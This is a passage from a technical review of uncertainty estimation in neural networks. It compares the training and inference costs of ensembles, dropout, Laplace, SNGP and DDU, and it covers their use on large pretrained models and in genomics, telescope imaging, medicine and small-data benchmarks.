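| Mean-field inference | One run, usually longer | 51 million | One per weight sample | 102 MB |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One run | 25.6 million | One per dropout sample | None |
| Last-layer Laplace with Kronecker factors | One run, plus a pass over the training set | 25.6 million | 1 | 21 MB |
| Five-member ensemble | Five runs | 128 million | 5 | 409 MB |
| SNGP with one shared covariance matrix | One run with spectral normalisation | 26.6 million | 1 | 8 MB |
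| DDU with a full covariance matrix per class | One run with spectral normalisation, plus a pass over the training set | 25.6 million | 1 | 17 GB |

The user chooses the number of samples for mean-field inference and dropout. Hofman and colleagues drew 100 samples for each in their benchmark but used an ensemble of only ten networks. Dropout therefore needed ten times as many forward passes as the ensemble, and its scores were mostly no better than a single network's.

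The Laplace figure depends on approximating the Hessian with Kronecker factors. A full Hessian for the last layer's 2 million weights would have 4.2 trillion entries, whereas the two factors, 2,048 × 2,048 and 1,000 × 1,000, have 5.2 million together.

SNGP's memory use depends on whether the classes share a covariance matrix. With 1,024 random features, one matrix has about a million entries and takes 4.2 MB, but separate matrices for 1,000 classes would take 4.2 GB. For devices that need very fast predictions, Liu and colleagues replace the sampling at SNGP's output layer with the shrinkage formula, which saves a little more time.

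DDU needs by far the most memory. Each class needs a 2,048 × 2,048 covariance matrix, so 1,000 classes need 4.2 billion entries. Gillis and Trappenberg list DDU's inference compute as that of one network, which is correct if one counts only passes. But evaluating 1,000 densities with full matrices takes about 4.2 billion multiplications per image, roughly as many as a pass through ResNet-50 (about 4.1 billion). Because each matrix is symmetric, careful code can halve both the memory and the arithmetic.

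Sharing one covariance matrix among all the classes removes the problem. The matrix takes 17 MB and adds negligible computation compared with the network's. Sharing also avoids the shortage of images per class on ImageNet, because the matrix is estimated from all 1.28 million images. However, it assumes that every class has the same shape in feature space.

### Measured times

*Benchmarking Scalable Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Organ Segmentation* (2023) is one of the few studies to time many methods on the same task, marking the pancreas in medical scans with a network of 4.8 million weights. The ensemble had four members, and the times for dropout, SWAG and the rank-one Bayesian network are for one sample.

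| | Training (hours) | Inference (seconds) | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 4.8 | 0.26 | 4.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.7 | 0.25 per sample | 4.8 |
| SWAG | 8.8 | 0.29 per sample | 9.6 |
| BatchEnsemble | 12.6 | 0.87 | 4.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 19.2 | 1.03 | 19.2 |
| Rank-one Bayesian network | 43.6 | 0.77 per sample | 4.8 |

A method that needs little extra storage can still take much longer to train and run. The rank-one Bayesian network, which makes only a few vectors per layer random, stores hardly more than the single network but took nine times as long to train. BatchEnsemble also stores almost nothing extra. Gillis and Trappenberg list it as needing the same computation as one network for training and inference, but here it took 2.6 times as long to train and 3.4 times as long to run, because each member still has its own activations in every layer.

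The ensemble's times are exactly four times the single network's, so they appear to be calculated rather than measured. Running the four members in parallel can take much less time. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Deep Multi-Comprehension Ensemble* (2024) reports 9.4 milliseconds for three 18-layer networks running in parallel on one GPU, against 9.3 for one of them alone. A single 62-layer network of the same total size took 17.0 milliseconds, because its layers must run in sequence. The parallel ensemble therefore adds almost no delay for a single image, but a service with millions of users would still need more hardware, because the three networks use capacity that could otherwise process other images.

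With the same number of samples, dropout and ensembles need the same computation per prediction and differ only in training. In *UQ-ARMED* (2022), which used small networks for clustered data and 30 samples per method, inference took 1.9 seconds for both. Training took about 4 seconds for dropout and 115 to 120 seconds for the ensembles.

Ensembles usually have five or ten members, though, and dropout often uses 50 or 100 samples, so which method uses less computation in total depends on how many predictions the model will make. If training ResNet-50 takes 90 passes over ImageNet's 1.28 million images, and training on an image takes as much computation as three predictions because the network also has to compute gradients, then one run takes as much computation as 346 million predictions by a single network. A five-member ensemble needs four extra runs, equivalent to about 1.4 billion predictions.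 Dropout with 100 samples needs no extra runs but 95 more forward passes per image than the ensemble, so it has used more computation in total after about 15 million images.

For small networks, even a large relative increase in running time may not matter. *Learning Uncertainty with Artificial Neural Networks for Improved Remaining Time Prediction* (2021) reports that 50 dropout passes took 32 seconds for 181,189 business records, against 0.65 seconds for the ordinary network. That is 49 times as long but still less than 0.2 milliseconds per record. The task was regression, but the ratio would be much the same for a classifier.

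The Laplace approximation does most of its computation in a one-off fitting step. In experiments on handwritten digits, *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) found that this step took as long as predicting about 1,700 to 1,900 batches of 64 inputs. In the same study, one ensemble member took 17 to 27 times as long to run as an ordinary network. The two should take equally long, so the study's inference times probably include overhead from the test code.

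Researchers face these computing demands too. Hofman and colleagues trained a single model in about three hours on ImageNet and half an hour on CIFAR-10, while their ten-member ensembles took about 25 hours and five hours, respectively. The ImageNet models were trained for only 20 epochs from downloaded pretrained weights, so training ten networks from scratch would take several times longer.

### Large pretrained models

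Full ensembles of large language models are hard to afford. A model with 7 billion weights takes 14 GB at 16 bits per weight, so an ensemble of five takes 70 GB and requires five training runs. Mean-field inference over all the weights would double the storage of a single model and require many passes for each answer. Two kinds of method avoid most of this storage and computation by leaving the pretrained weights unchanged.

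The first confines the uncertainty to the last layer. Suppose the transformer has 4,096 features and sorts news articles into four classes. The last layer then has 16,384 weights, and even a full Hessian takes only about 1 GB. Four DDU covariance matrices take 268 MB, so memory is no longer a problem when there are few classes. The limit is then the number of labelled articles, because each matrix needs more than 4,096 examples to have full rank. SNGP's output layer is equally small, but its spectral normalisation requires changing the hidden weights.

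The second kind uses low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction ABᵀ, where A and B have a few columns each. If A and B have eight columns and two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices are adapted in each of 32 layers, one adapter set has 4.2 million weights, or 0.06% of the model. Five sets take up 42 MB, and a mean-field posterior over one set needs 8.4 million parameters.

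Adapters reduce training compute and storage but not prediction compute. Each member computes different internal vectors from the first adapted layer onwards, so five members still need five passes. In a 32-layer model, adapting only the last four layers lets the members share the computation of the first 28, which reduces the total from 160 layer computations to 48, 1.5 times as many as a single model needs. But sharing weights also tends to make the members' predictions more similar.

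In 2026, Hofman and colleagues tested last-layer methods directly on ImageNet, though their pretrained backbone was a residual network rather than a transformer. The ensemble of ten last layers, whose epistemic term was no better than chance on CIFAR-10, detected near out-of-distribution images with an AUROC of 0.681 and far ones with 0.733, against 0.777 and 0.779 for the plain network. A variational posterior over the last layer scored 0.683 and 0.708, also below the plain network. Only the Laplace approximation, which its developers recommend confining to the last layer, beat the plain network on both.

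Ensembles of last layers fail because, with the features fixed, the last layer's loss has a single minimum. Members trained from different random starts therefore converge to the same solution, and any remaining disagreement reflects unfinished training. This holds for both transformers and residual networks. A Laplace posterior avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on random starts.

Gillis and Trappenberg describe a similar result for dropout. Switching off units only before the last layer lets the user compute the features once and then repeat a small calculation. Brosse and colleagues found in 2020 that this clearly improved on the plain softmax but gave only part of the benefit of a full ensemble or of dropout throughout the network.

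### Genomics

Applied studies test whether uncertainty estimates react to the faults that occur in real data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026) compared mean-field Bayesian networks, Monte Carlo dropout and ten-member ensembles on two kinds of task, predicting which protein binds to a stretch of DNA or RNA and identifying a cell's type from the activity of its genes. They trained all three methods to similar accuracy, repeated everything with five random seeds, and used the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities as the uncertainty score.

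They then introduced one fault at a time. In simulated DNA with six proteins, they swapped the labels of half the examples for two of the proteins. In the cell data, they cut the training examples for one cell type from 2,673 to 587. Finally, they applied networks trained on human RNA to eight coronavirus genomes. The first three rows below show how many times larger the typical standard deviation became.

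| | Mean-field network | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped labels: the two affected proteins | 90 | 74 | 28 |
| Swapped labels: the four other proteins | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Fewer training cells: the affected cell type | 49 | 1 | 2.3 |
| AUROC for detecting coronavirus sequences | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Saran and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian network responds most consistently and specifically. The cell experiment supports this best, because removing data should raise epistemic uncertainty and only the Bayesian network's uncertainty rose sharply. Dropout's uncertainty didn't respond because it was already high for every cell, with a median standard deviation of at least 0.14 at 98–99% accuracy. It was probably high because the classifier had only ten units per layer and dropped 30% of them.

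The label experiment is harder to interpret. Swapped labels are noise, so a good posterior should predict probabilities near one half for the two proteins, with little disagreement between samples. Disagreement and mutual information both rose anyway. Saran and colleagues acknowledge that the increase marks the corrupted classes but isn't in itself the correct response to noisy labels. They also decline to rank the methods on this test, because the order changes when they measure the spread only for the predicted class.

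Saran and colleagues also tested the three methods on real RNA data. They enlarged the training sets of two proteins, one of them tenfold, and left the third almost unchanged, going from 816 to 825 sequences. The ensemble became more confident about all three proteins, whereas the other two methods became less certain when predicting the third. Saran and colleagues count this against the ensemble, because the third protein is now relatively rare and they think uncertainty about it should rise. But the new training data contain no less information about that protein and much more about the others, so the ensemble's lower epistemic uncertainty is defensible.

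Despite its advantage, the Bayesian network also needed longer training in every scenario and was sensitive to the learning rate. When sequences could bind several proteins, one of its five runs on balanced data reached an accuracy of 0.65, while the others reached 0.92 to 0.95. Accuracy for dropout and the ensemble varied by less than 0.03 between runs.

Saran and colleagues trained a Bayesian network to predict binding sites for 27 proteins and discarded predictions with a standard deviation of 0.1 or more. This kept 65% of the predictions and raised the mean average precision, a measure of how well the network ranks true sites above others, from 0.20 to 0.22. The filter removed proportionally more of the rare proteins' true sites. They ran no other method on this task, so the small gain doesn't show that the task needs a Bayesian network.

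The cell task also resembles the low-compute set-up for large pretrained models, because a separate network had compressed each cell's gene activity to 20 numbers and only the small classifier on top was probabilistic. Saran and colleagues note that such a classifier can be uncertain only about differences that the compressed numbers preserve. Their study does not include a distance-aware network, which would depend even more on those numbers.

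### Telescope images

Astronomers look for exploding stars by subtracting an older picture of the sky from a new one. Most of what remains is faults, such as those caused by slight misalignment. Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, trained networks to tell stars from faults without human labels. They used 51,550 artificial stars that they inserted into images, and 43,607 detections from the real survey, all of which they labelled as faults although some were genuine.

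They compared an ordinary network, dropout, a deep ensemble and a repulsive ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ. Their own method trains two networks that select cleaner examples for each other, then applies dropout to both. The test set contained 4,820 detections they had classified by inspecting each object's brightness over time. The last column shows the rank correlation between uncertainty and signal strength, which should be negative because faint objects are harder to classify.

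| | Negative log-likelihood | ECE | Correlation with signal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.453 | 0.063 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.334 | 0.041 | −0.239 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.314 | 0.054 | −0.290 |
| Repulsive ensemble | 0.308 | 0.051 | −0.271 |
| Two networks with dropout | 0.292 | 0.038 | −0.296 |

The deep ensemble had a better log-likelihood than dropout but was less well calibrated, possibly because every member learned from the same mislabelled training data.

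Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues present their method as an alternative to large ensembles that needs less computation, and it does need only two training runs. But the comparison doesn't show that its advantage comes from better uncertainty estimates, because its two networks were also trained in a way that resists wrong labels and the ensembles were not. A fair comparison would use an ensemble of networks trained the same way. The method's lead over the ensembles is also small, and the 4,820 detections come from only 306 objects, so they are far from independent.

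Uncertainty rose where astronomers would expect it to. For supernovae, the best method's average standard deviation was 0.074 near peak brightness and 0.180 more than 50 days from the peak, where accuracy fell to 75%. The study did not include any mean-field or distance-aware networks.

### Medicine

An early medical comparison came in 2019, when Filos and colleagues tested Bayesian methods on diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. Band and colleagues published a broader benchmark in 2021, using two public collections of retina photographs. Their networks classified the photographs they were sure about, referred the rest to a specialist, and were scored on the quality of their own classifications.

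Band and colleagues also tested two realistic differences between training and test data. In one, the networks trained on American photographs and classified Indian ones. In the other, the training data lacked the most severe cases. Most earlier tests had used artificial blur or unrelated images, which a clinic is unlikely to encounter.

de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, reviewed 53 studies of electrical recordings from the brain, heart, eyes and muscles. Their search first produced 90 candidates, of which they rejected 40, in 14 cases because "Bayesian neural network" referred to a way of preventing overfitting and not to uncertainty. A count of papers that mention the term would therefore overstate how widely researchers in this field use the method.

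The review distinguishes four uses of uncertainty, each with different requirements: informing a clinician, declining to answer, improving the classifier, and deciding when to order another test. To decline to answer, a system only needs to rank its predictions well by how likely they are to be wrong. A clinician needs a number with a clear meaning. Ordering another test helps only if the model's uncertainty resembles the clinician's.

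A neurologist takes about two hours to score one overnight brain recording for sleep stages. A classifier could save a lot of this work by scoring the clear parts and leaving only the doubtful ones to the neurologist. A more ambitious system would use the two kinds of uncertainty to choose between making a new recording and asking an expert, but de Jong and colleagues consider this infeasible in classification with current methods.

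Filtering a recorded signal more heavily makes the classifier's task easier to learn but may remove information about the label. It therefore lowers epistemic uncertainty but may raise aleatoric uncertainty, so two laboratories with the same patients and network could report different splits between the two if they filter differently.

### Small data sets

Medical data sets are often small, which can make comparisons between methods unreliable, as Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*. They drew 50 training sets of each size from 30 to 500 examples and trained six methods on each, including dropout, SWAG, mean-field inference and deep ensembles. They scored the predictions with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a predicted distribution over a number with the actual value. Then they estimated the probability that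 one method is truly better than another, averaged over training sets. The table gives the probability that dropout is better than the ensemble.

| Training examples | 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy use of buildings | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Strength of concrete | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Movement of a robot arm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
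| Resistance of yacht hulls | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

With 50 examples, dropout is almost certainly better than the ensemble on three of the data sets and worse on one. On the building data, the ranking reverses between 100 and 200 examples. No single sample size makes the ranking reliable across data sets.

A real difference between methods may not show up in one experiment. On the simulated data with 50 examples, dropout's average score is better by about 0.015, and this advantage is clearly real. But scores vary so much between training sets that a researcher who trains each method once would find dropout ahead only 72% of the time.

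These results come from five regression data sets and networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether the same patterns hold for classifiers, and they do not test distance-aware networks. The causes, variation between training samples and between training runs, also apply to classifiers. The Bayesian network's failed runs in the genomics study are an example of variation between training runs.

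Small test sets also add noise to classifier results. With 200 test patients, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about two percentage points, and the calibration error depends heavily on only about 20 mistakes. Zhan and colleagues avoided this noise by using one fixed test set for each data set.
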